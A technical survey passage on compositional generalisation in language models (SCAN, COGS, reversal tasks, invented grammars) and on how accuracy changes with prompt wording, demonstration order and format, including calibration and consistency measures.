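The best-known tests of this kind come from before the era of large general models. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands that a network has to translate into actions. Here is one:

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. The language has only 13 words and 6 actions, so anyone who has worked out what each word does can carry out every command. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, on part of SCAN and tested them on the rest. They divided the commands in several ways:

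| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a random 80% | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| those that need up to 22 actions | those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "turn left" by itself, and all commands without it | combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "jump" by itself, and all commands without it | combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

A person who knows "jump", "run" and "run twice" can work out "jump twice", but the networks almost never did. They did much better with "turn left", probably because the action LTURN also occurred in the answers to other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". When Lake and Baroni added 32 combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 88.4%. So the networks could generalise, but they needed far more examples than someone applying a rule would.

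Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger fragment of English. The network has to turn a sentence into a logical form that states who did what:

| | Sentence | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A hedgehog ate the cake. | `*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)` |
| Test | The baby liked the hedgehog. | `*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2,x1) AND like.theme(x2,x4)` |

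The number after each *x* is the word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". "Hedgehog" appears only as the subject in the training sentences but is the object in the test sentence, so the network has to label it as the theme (the thing liked) instead of the agent.

Kim and Linzen trained three small networks without pretraining. The networks scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16% to 35% on 21 kinds of new combination. Most of their successes on the new combinations involved a familiar word in a new role. Accuracy was close to zero on new sentence structures. For example, the training set had phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the networks failed when such a phrase was the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned."

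The networks also failed on sentences with more nested clauses or phrases than the training set contained. In 90.3% of these errors, the network ended its output too early. SCAN's long commands caused a similar problem. When Lake and Baroni forced their best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

In both tests the rule linking input to output never changes, so these are covariate shifts. But the scores depend on more than understanding the sentence. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of COGS's notation strongly affect how well models do. A model may correctly identify who liked whom and still be marked wrong because its output is in the wrong form.

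### What later models achieved

Pretraining solved part of the problem. *On Conditional and Compositional Language Model Differentiable Prompting* (2023) reports that the pretrained model T5, after tuning on SCAN, got 98.3% of the "jump" combinations right, presumably because it had already learned from ordinary text that "jump" behaves like "walk" and "run". It scored 5.2% on the long commands, worse than the recurrent networks of 2017.

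Larger models have made little difference to this. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The Llama scored 11.9% on SCAN's long commands and 81.1% on COGS, while the Qwen scored 18.4% and 82.1%. Their mistakes often reproduced a structure common in the training set.

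Fu and Liu then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a whole output for being correct instead of correcting it word by word. Accuracy on the long commands rose to between 18.5% and 23.4%. When the models could make many attempts at each item, however, the extra training made little difference. It seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give correct answers that they could already produce.

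According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), several specialised methods reach near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, but they need either extra training data or drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work at scale.

Prompting reached a near-perfect score on SCAN without any tuning. With an ordinary prompt, a version of GPT-3 got only 16.7% right on a compositional split, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) recounts, but newer prompting methods raised this to 99.7%. One of them is least-to-most prompting, which *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) applied to SCAN's long commands. The model first breaks a command into parts, following 8 demonstrations of how to do so. It then translates the parts in order, following 14 more demonstrations, and each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next. For instance,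 *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) splits "look around right thrice and walk twice" into:

1. look right
2. look around right
3. look around right thrice
4. walk twice

The 22 demonstrations replaced a training set of 16,990 commands. But the researchers chose them to suit SCAN, whose grammar has only about 20 rules, so the prompt supplied much of the method. The result is good evidence that a prompted model can apply a decomposition it is given, but weaker evidence that it would find one on its own.

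*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2022) found that increasing the size of fully tuned models either did not improve compositional generalisation or made it worse. With in-context learning, larger models did better than smaller ones, but they usually still did worse than smaller tuned models.

A model can also learn to break a long task into shorter ones. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. They trained it both on its own and inside a harness, a program that controls what text each call to the model receives. In their best harness, the long text stays outside the prompt, and the model writes code that splits it and sends the pieces to further calls. The model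 on its own often scored higher on the short training tasks, but the model in the harness did better on the long ones, with scores close to those it had reached in training.

Zhang and colleagues say this is because each call receives an input that is "locally in-distribution", even if the whole task is not. The same test can therefore count as out-of-distribution for the whole system but in-distribution for a single call.

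Long chains of deduction are still difficult for strong general models. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight models on problems with two possible answers and an increasing number of steps. Beyond a depth of 10, several models scored close to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the leading model up to depth 12 but was near chance at 22, while GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16. Stronger models have appeared since. The deeper problems also had longer texts, so the number of steps may not be the only cause of the errors.

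### Invented facts in the parameters or in the prompt

SCAN and COGS test whether a model can apply a rule to a new input. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* tests whether a model can draw conclusions from facts it has been taught. Lampinen and colleagues either tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a collection of made-up facts or put the same collection into its prompt. They then asked the model about things that follow from the facts but that the text never states.

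One dataset, from earlier work, describes fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description in training, and the test gives the description and asks for the name. Tuned models are known to fail at this, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Two more datasets use nonsense words in simple comparisons and in syllogisms, which derive a third statement from two others.

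The largest dataset uses a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. Lampinen and colleagues replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes", and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. This kept the relations between the facts realistic while preventing the model from relying on what it already knew. The wrong answers in the test were true of some other category, so the model could not rule them out just because the words never occurred together.

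The published text describes most of the results in words:

| The model learns | The test asks for | Tuned | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | the name, given the description | near zero | nearly perfect |
| femp are more dangerous than glon | glon are *less* dangerous than femp | lower | somewhat higher |
| All glon are yomp. All troff are glon. | All troff are yomp | above chance | much higher |
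| gruds are a type of abmes (in the hierarchy) | abmes include gruds | above chance | higher |
| only the parent category of some animal | everything that follows from it | low | barely higher |

The near-zero score in the first row is below the 25% expected from guessing. A second group of celebrities had appeared in training in both orders, so some names had followed a description. The tuned model always chose one of those names, whatever the question. The score therefore reflects a strong bias towards names that had followed descriptions in training, as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

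Tuning did better on reversals in the hierarchy, where other facts can support the same answer. If the model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can also use the fact about wings to infer that eagles are a type of bird.

Prompting's advantage also depended on the model. With a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompting did worse than tuning on some tests, including syllogisms in the hierarchy. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the articles into the prompt, because the model performed worse with longer prompts. The articles repeat many facts, so this probably put prompting at only a small disadvantage.

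### Adding inferences to the tuning data

Lampinen and colleagues used prompting to improve tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked it to infer what follows from each document combined with the others. Then they tuned on the original text plus the model's outputs. The tuned model now did about as well as the prompted one on the celebrity reversals, and better on several other tests.

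In a follow-up paper, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) found a limit to this remedy. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two separate sets of facts and added inferences for only one. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary tuning. It had learned the added inferences but no general ability to draw such inferences itself. Even on the first set, some of the gain on reversals probably came from added inferences that matched the test questions exactly.

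Chaudhry and colleagues had more success training the model to reason before it answers. A stronger model wrote examples of how to recall and combine stored facts, and reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers. This training did carry over to the second set of facts. On syllogisms in the first set, the model performed about as well as one with all the facts in its prompt.

Pure reversals, where no other fact helps, remained difficult. The model could generate a name, recall facts about that person and check whether the description fit, and this brought its performance well above chance. But it often made mistakes when checking, and still performed far worse than the prompted model.

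### Learning an invented grammar

Ghosh and colleagues, whose MultiNLI results appeared among the direct comparisons, also found tuning ahead on familiar data in their invented languages. They argue that a fair comparison of tuning and prompting has to meet three conditions:

- **A precisely specified task.** The model only has to recognise the pattern in a set of strings. It gets no instructions, because different models may interpret the same instruction differently.
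- **Equal resources.** Both methods get the same strings, and each is judged at its best setting.
- **A comparable score.** The score has to mean the same thing for both methods and for every model.

In their view earlier studies, including that of Mosbach and colleagues, missed at least one of these.

The invented languages come from probabilistic grammars. A start symbol expands into smaller units, which expand again over several levels until only digits remain. At the lowest level, for example, the unit A10 becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3", each with a probability of one half. Even a short string takes 23 such choices, so any particular string of this kind has a probability of 0.5²³, about 1 in 8 million.

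The obvious measure of learning is the loss on new strings, averaged over the tokens of a string *s*:

loss(s) = −(1/|s|) Σ log p(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1})

A low loss on legal strings does not prove that a model knows the rules, because as it learns, its loss also falls on illegal strings that resemble legal ones. Losses also differ between models for other reasons, such as vocabulary. Ghosh and colleagues therefore made near-misses by adding, deleting or replacing one token in a legal string, and used a parser to check that the result was illegal. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen legal string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen near-miss. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect learner.

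These are the averages for their 18 models, by family, for one language:

| Model family | Tuned, average over 1 to 1,024 strings | In context, up to 32 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns use different numbers of strings, so they show how much the families differ, not how far tuning is ahead of prompting. With enough strings, such as 512, every tuned model scored above 0.99. With equal numbers of strings, tuning usually did better, though prompting came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In-context learning varied much more than tuning, and newer or larger models were not always better at it. Llama-2-7B, for instance, did better than Llama-3.1-8B.

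In-context learning also depended on which symbols the language used. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same and replaced the digits with letters or with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining data. In-context learning performed worst with the rare tokens, while the performance of tuned models changed much less.

### Changed grammars and changed genres

To test generalisation, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five of the grammar's rules after the model had learned the original. Tuning and prompting now performed about equally well, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule. On MultiNLI, by contrast, tuning had outperformed prompting on both new and familiar genres.

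They attribute the difference to the natural data. MultiNLI's genres are not clearly separate distributions, so a test on a new genre may be close to an in-distribution test, and tuning also does better on in-distribution tests in the invented languages.

The taxonomies suggest a further reason. The rule for entailment stays the same in a new genre, so what the model learned about it in tuning still applies. Changing the grammar is closer to a concept shift because it alters which strings are legal. For example, the first alteration introduces the sequence "1 3 2", which is impossible in the original language. About 98% of strings in the new language contain it at least once, as calculated from the grammar's probabilities.

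A model that has learned the original grammar perfectly should assign such strings a low probability, and neither its training nor its prompt indicates that the rules have changed. Low scores on the more distant languages are therefore not really failures to learn. Ghosh and colleagues recommend in-context learning for unfamiliar languages because, they argue, it leaves the model's general abilities intact, which may be true but is not established by equal scores on this test.

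### Why the two studies can both be right

Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting generalised better than tuning, while Ghosh and colleagues found that tuning outperformed prompting on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data. These results are compatible because the tasks differ.

In the grammar task, test strings have the same form as the training strings. Tuning makes strings of that form more probable, which is what the test measures, and more examples help. In the reversal task, the model has to use a fact in a form it never trained on. Tuning on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" makes the description more probable after the name, but need not make the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can look up the description and read off the name. *Latent learning* (2025) therefore argues that a memory of past examples complements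 what a model stores in its parameters, since the model can reuse the examples more flexibly.

"Out-of-distribution" also means something different in each study. The reversed fact follows from the training data, so a good reasoner should get it right, whereas the altered grammar does not follow from the original one.

In a small experiment that falls between the two, Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, a little like taking a derivative, and tested whether models could apply it to new combinations of familiar types of expression. Prompting generally did better than tuning with few examples, but it hardly improved with more, while tuning kept improving. Both methods did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, unlike the networks that failed on SCAN.

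The models probably contribute to the difference as well. Ghosh and colleagues used open models without instruction tuning, none larger than 13 billion parameters, and some could barely learn the grammar from a prompt. Neither study tested the other's task on its own models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the models.

### Problems with made-up data

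Invented words stop a model from relying on what it learned in pretraining, but they can also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to what the experiment is testing. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model did much worse on the reversals, although the logic was the same. The rare tokens in the grammar experiments had a similar effect. Tuning can make strange words familiar through repetition, so tests that use many of them probably underestimate prompting.

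Data written by a program can contain shortcuts, just as data written by crowdworkers does. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLADDER, a program that writes yes/no questions about cause and effect. CLADDER can write new questions at any time, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the exact items. Many of the questions describe a network of causes, list some probabilities and ask whether an action would make an outcome more likely. But a model can almost always answer these by comparing only the first two probabilities.

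A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 87% on CLADDER using only surface features of the text. Four open language models that had probably never been trained on CLADDER-style questions scored between 52% and 64%. After tuning on 16,000 such questions, all four scored above 94%.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted the description of the causal network, without which the questions have no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This alone is not conclusive, because a competent reasoner might compare the two probabilities when nothing else is available. But models that did well on CLADDER did no better than guessing on CounterBench, a separate test with similar questions. A researcher who relies on generated data should therefore check the result on items from a second, independently written program.

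## Tests that change only the prompt

Challenge sets, new domains and invented languages all change the test items or the data that a model learns from. A prompt has other parts that can change while the test item stays the same, such as the wording of the instruction, the layout, the order of the demonstrations and the words that stand for the labels. Here are two prompts for the same pair of sentences:

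> Two bakers are carrying trays of bread into the shop. Based on that information, is the claim "Some people are carrying food" true, false, or inconclusive?

> Assume it is true that two bakers are carrying trays of bread into the shop. Therefore, "Some people are carrying food" is guaranteed, possible, or impossible?

Most people would make the same judgement about two sentences if the instruction were reworded, but a prompted model may not. A classifier tuned with a new output layer can't fail in this way, because it receives only the two sentences and no instruction.

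### Order, label bias and format

Some of the largest effects came from the earliest tests. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) kept the demonstrations the same and changed only their order. Some orders gave results close to the best published ones, while others did no better than guessing. This happened with models of every size tested and did not depend on a particular set of demonstrations. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another, so a developer can't simply reuse it.

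*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) traced part of this instability in GPT-3 to three biases. The model favoured labels that were common among the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its pretraining data, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia". The proposed remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias with a test item that has no content, such as "N/A", and divides it out:

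calibrated score = p(label | test item) / p(label | "N/A")

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the input "N/A" and 0.6 for a real review. The calibrated scores for the review are 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for negative, so the answer changes from positive to negative.

Researchers also disagreed about whether the labels in demonstrations have to be correct. As Weber and colleagues recount, Min and colleagues found in 2022 that correctness mattered less than the choice of examples and the set of possible labels. Yoo and colleagues replied that correct labels matter, but how much depends on the model's size and how wordy the instruction is. Wei and colleagues later showed that in some setups a model can learn a nonsensical link between inputs and labels from its demonstrations. Demonstrations may therefore help a model recognise a familiar task in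 some cases and teach it a new rule in others.

Spacing, punctuation and capitalisation can also affect accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) reported differences of up to 76 accuracy points between formats for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove this sensitivity. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so a comparison in a single fixed format can favour one model by chance. *State of What Art?* found that rewording the instruction also changed both the scores and the ranking of 20 models on 39 tasks.

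### 1,536 setups for the same 600 items

Each of these studies varied one or two parts of the prompt. Weber and colleagues varied many at once in their second experiment, after their first had found that the source of the demonstrations hardly mattered. They tested the same LLaMA and Alpaca models on 600 items from ANLI, the inference dataset that people wrote to fool tuned models. They combined four model sizes, three ways of choosing the demonstrations' labels and seven choices with two options each, which gave 1,536 setups.

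Some of these factors should improve a model's answers, while others should make no difference to a robust model:

| Factor | Options | Should it matter? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the target instruction | two best or two worst of 15 templates | yes | largest gain at every model size |
| Instruction tuning | Alpaca or LLaMA | yes | consistent gain |
| Number of demonstrations | 5 or 2 | yes | small gain, not significant |
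| Balanced labels | balanced or random | yes | small gain, not significant |
| Calibration | with or without | yes | loss for all but the smallest model |
| Wording of the target instruction | two templates of similar accuracy | no | gain or loss, depending on the setup |
| Wording around the demonstrations | same as the target's or mixed | no | none, or a slight gain |
| Task in the demonstrations | inference or paraphrase detection | no | loss for large models |
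| One label only | all demonstrations share a label, or not | no | loss for large models |

The large models' accuracy ranged from below chance (about 33% with three labels) to 67%. The wording around the test item itself, called the "target instruction", mattered far more than anything in the demonstrations. Part of this result follows from the design, because Weber and colleagues picked the best and worst templates by their accuracy on ANLI before measuring how much the choice affected accuracy. The two prompts about the bakers follow one of the best templates and one of the worst.

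The comparison between two equally good templates avoids this problem. Here the interesting measure is whether the model gives the same answers, since two prompts can have the same accuracy and be right about different items. The simplest measure is output consistency, which *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines as the share of items that receive the same answer under different templates. Weber and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which also allows for agreement by chance:

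κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model answers 100 true-or-false items under two prompts:

| | Prompt B: true | Prompt B: false |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A: true | 40 | 20 |
| Prompt A: false | 10 | 30 |

The two prompts' answers agree on 70 of the 100 items. Prompt A yields "true" 60% of the time and prompt B 50%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If each prompt is right on 15 of the 30 disputed items, their accuracies are identical, and an ordinary accuracy test would miss the disagreement.

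Weber and colleagues calculated kappa only on items that the model got right in at least one of the two conditions. This makes the measure depend less on accuracy, but repeating the same mistake then doesn't count as consistency. Kappa was low when they switched between the two good templates, and very low when the demonstrations came from another task. Larger and instruction-tuned models were more consistent.

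They also looked for interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another, by running an analysis of variance on all pairs and triplets of factors. A factor that helps with one template and hurts with another can have an average effect of zero, although it matters in every setup. The quality of the instruction interacted with many other factors. Calibration had eight significant interactions, more than any other factor, and under certain instructions it even contributed to the 7-billion-parameter models' best scores. The number of demonstrations and the balance of their labels had few or no interactions, so a developer can expect their small gains in most setups.

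Calibration may have a poor record because it corrects for label bias, which was weaker in the larger and instruction-tuned models. Before the main experiment, Weber and colleagues found that these models spread their answers more evenly, while the smaller ones tended to give one label to most items. When there is less bias to correct, calibration can introduce errors of its own.

Weber and colleagues found that the demonstrations had weak effects, but they drew new ones at random for each test item, which averages out lucky and unlucky orders. Their results therefore don't necessarily contradict the early results on order, and they don't show that order is harmless for a developer who uses the same demonstrations every time. *Order Matters* (2025), which compared the effects of choosing and ordering demonstrations, still found that order was significant and that orders that work everywhere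 are hard to identify. Weber and colleagues also took all their test items from one difficult dataset. They acknowledge that an easier task would have revealed more about the small models, which did poorly in many setups.

### Attempts to reduce format sensitivity

Calibration has since done better in a wider comparison, though only under favourable conditions. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested several remedies on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks with eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each task they varied details such as capitals, separators and the numbering of options, then calculated the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats. The baseline was a prompt with two demonstrations:

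| Remedy | How it works | Accuracy against the baseline | Models with a clearly smaller spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | subtracts each label's average score over a batch of items | higher for all 8 models | 6 of 8 |
| Template Ensembles | averages the label probabilities from several formats | lower | 4 of 8 |
| LoRA with varied formats | tunes the model on labelled examples in many formats | much higher | 1 of 8 |

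The tuned models were the most accurate, but tuning on many formats barely reduced their sensitivity to format. Template Ensembles lost accuracy because one bad format could skew the average.

Seleznyov and colleagues then changed the data, resampling each task so that 90% of the items had the same label. They call this a covariate shift, but in Moreno-Torres and colleagues' terms it is closer to a prior probability shift. It harmed Batch Calibration most, because that method lowers the scores of labels that the model predicts often, which is a mistake when those labels really are common. On a measure that accounts for unequal classes, Batch Calibration's average rank among the five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while the uncorrected baseline's improved from 2.9 to 2.7. A remedy for prompt sensitivity can therefore make a system more vulnerable to an ordinary shift in the data.

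The LoRA models performed well on new combinations of familiar format elements, but they had gained little robustness to format, so they had little to lose. When Seleznyov and colleagues trained them on a different dataset, their accuracy fell below the baseline. Their high accuracy on the original tasks had depended heavily on training data that matched those tasks.

More elaborate training has not solved the problem either. Sadrieh and Štefánik (*Prompt-Robust Language Models*, 2026) trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from unseen tasks. Most of their training methods used several phrasings of each task. With every method, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 40% to 57% of performance.

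One of the methods penalises the model when two phrasings of an item lead to different output probabilities. For the two Llama models, it reduced these differences more than any other method on held-out items from the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Consistency can therefore fail to generalise, and here the failure fits the old category of a shift between tuning and test data.

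Putting only one phrasing in each training batch is simpler and often worked as well or better. On the smallest Llama, it raised the score for the worst phrasing from 0.210 to 0.363. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that different phrasings pulled 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions, which may be why mixing all the phrasings of an item in one batch worked less well.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

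Sadrieh and Štefánik's main score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a prompt that leads a model to phrase a correct answer differently from the reference would lower the score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the answers both by conventional rules and by asking another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each answer matched the correct one.

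On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional rule ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical ranking. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, conventional scoring was already almost as stable as the judge, because the scoring program recognises equivalent expressions.

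These averages hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were either right under every template or wrong under every template for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge and only 52% on GPQA, a harder benchmark. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, but for nearly half of the GPQA questions, whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template. Strict scoring can't be the cause, because people did the marking.

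*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge may also be sensitive to its own prompt. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. That helps to rule out a quirk of one model, but it doesn't show whether rewording the judge's instructions would change the results.

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured how often a program could read a model's answers. The same questions were put in five "wrappers", which asked for, say, a bare answer or JSON (a format that other programs can read). Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between the best and worst wrapper was 76 points for Phi-4, 55 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Much of the gap came from unreadable answers. When the prompt asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually put formatting marks before its answer, contrary to the instructions. The program could read only 2.8%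 of these outputs, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%.

Mehta also limited outputs to 24 tokens, which could easily cut off the answer when the wrapper required reasoning first, so some gaps are probably larger than they would be in normal use. Whether an unreadable answer is a scoring artefact depends on the purpose of the test. Such an answer is weak evidence of what the model knows, but if a company's software needs valid JSON, the system has failed.

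Seleznyov and colleagues also found that scoring explains only part of the sensitivity to format. They compared letting the model write its answer, which had to match exactly, with choosing the option to which the model gave the highest probability. The second method was less sensitive to format for all eight models, but some sensitivity remained. On a set of mathematics problems that require long answers, the steadier way of generating text differed from model to model.

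### Results for larger and newer models

Large models' scores usually vary less when the prompt format changes. On ten of their tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues measured an average spread between formats of 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. On individual tasks, the two large models' scores could still differ by 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced their average spread to 2.8 and 1.8 points, respectively.

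Large models can still be sensitive to the choice of prompt, however. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and concludes that scale does not eliminate the instability. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compared 50 open models and found that no model family was consistently the least sensitive.

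Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Many of their edits, such as typing errors, change the test item itself. Two groups of edits come closer to changing only the prompt. "Padding" puts characters such as quotation marks or line breaks at its beginning and end, and "augmentation" adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The table gives the drop in accuracy for the worst edit in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

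| Model | Padding | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 14.8 |

Picking the worst of several edits produces some drop even when scores differ only by chance, so the smallest drops may mean very little. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts:

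total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

If a model answers an item correctly under a share *q* of the prompts, the variance within that item is q(1 − q). This is zero for an item the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0.09 for one it gets right under nine prompts out of ten. Across all the edits Romanou and colleagues tested, variance within items made up about half of the total for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the prompt's effect, because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate its effect from randomness in the model's output. A large share also doesn't necessarily mean many errors, since the variance within items and the variance between them are both small for a model that gets almost everything right.

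*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert persona or with a constrained format. No model's score differed significantly between the three conditions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the scores were statistically equivalent to within two points, though the strongest models scored between 97% and 99%, which left little room for a better prompt to help. The small models' scores varied too much to establish equivalence.

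In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks in the benchmark's standard format, which includes demonstrations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored over 87% on all five. On one task where GPT-5.4 had done badly, it answered 143 of 154 questions correctly when given a simpler prompt without demonstrations. So a format can still cause a large failure in a strong model even when other models do well with it, and a developer who tries only one format might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

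### Prompts that a program finds

Developers can also use a program to search for a good prompt. AutoPrompt, for example, uses labelled examples to choose words for the empty slots in a template, without changing the model's parameters. The resulting prompts can look like nonsense. To get BERT to name a person's native language, the program found "[X]PA communerug speaks proper [Y]", where X is the person and Y the answer. BERT was right 85% of the time with this prompt, compared with 75% for "The native language of [X] is [Y]".

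Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, tested how robust discrete prompts are in natural language inference. They used RoBERTa-large and 200 training examples from either MultiNLI or CommitmentBank, a smaller inference dataset. When they shuffled the prompt words that AutoPrompt had chosen, accuracy on CommitmentBank fell from 68.3% to 54.2%. On MultiNLI it fell from 37.7% to 34.3%, but both figures are close to chance. Prompts found on one dataset also did worse on the other.

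Ishibashi and colleagues compared these automatic prompts with a handwritten one, whose accuracy on CommitmentBank fell by only about two points when they shuffled it. Two differences weaken this comparison. The handwritten prompt was just three punctuation marks around the two sentences, so shuffling changed it very little, whereas the automatic one had ten words or word pieces. They had also tuned the model's parameters for the handwritten prompt but not for the automatic one. The poor transfer between datasets is more informative. A program that fits a prompt to labelled examples can pick up peculiarities of those examples, much as tuning does.

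### A covariate shift or a different adaptation procedure

Published taxonomies allow two classifications of a reworded prompt. If the whole prompt is the input *x*, as in GenBench's formalism for prompted models, rewording it changes p(x) but not the right answer, so it is a covariate shift, like a change from photo captions to telephone calls. This classification suits a chat assistant, where users write their own prompts and both wording and subject vary naturally.

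In many other systems, a developer chooses one template and applies it to every item. That choice resembles the choice of random seed in tuning, which determines such things as the order of the training examples. Two tuning runs with different seeds can produce models that make different errors, even though the test data have not shifted. On this view, a template is part of the adaptation procedure, and researchers should report results over several templates, just as Mosbach and colleagues reported results over ten samples of tuning examples.

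Good formats and orders often don't carry over between models, which gives this second view some support. If a format caused errors because it was rare in ordinary text, models trained on similar text should have trouble with the same formats. This evidence is not decisive, because the models' training data also differ, and outsiders often can't check how.

The comparison with a seed is limited because an instruction has meaning. In the second prompt about the bakers, the options are "guaranteed", "possible" and "impossible". Anything guaranteed is also possible, so a model that answers "possible" is not strictly wrong, although the dataset counts only "guaranteed" as correct. The new wording has partly changed the rule that links inputs to answers, so this case is closer to a concept shift. Some of that template's low accuracy may come from its ambiguity rather than model instability.

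*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests language models used as judges to score answers. It treats small changes to the prompt (typing errors, line breaks and synonyms) as noise that a reliable judge should withstand. A restructured prompt is effectively "a new measurement instrument", which researchers should test separately.

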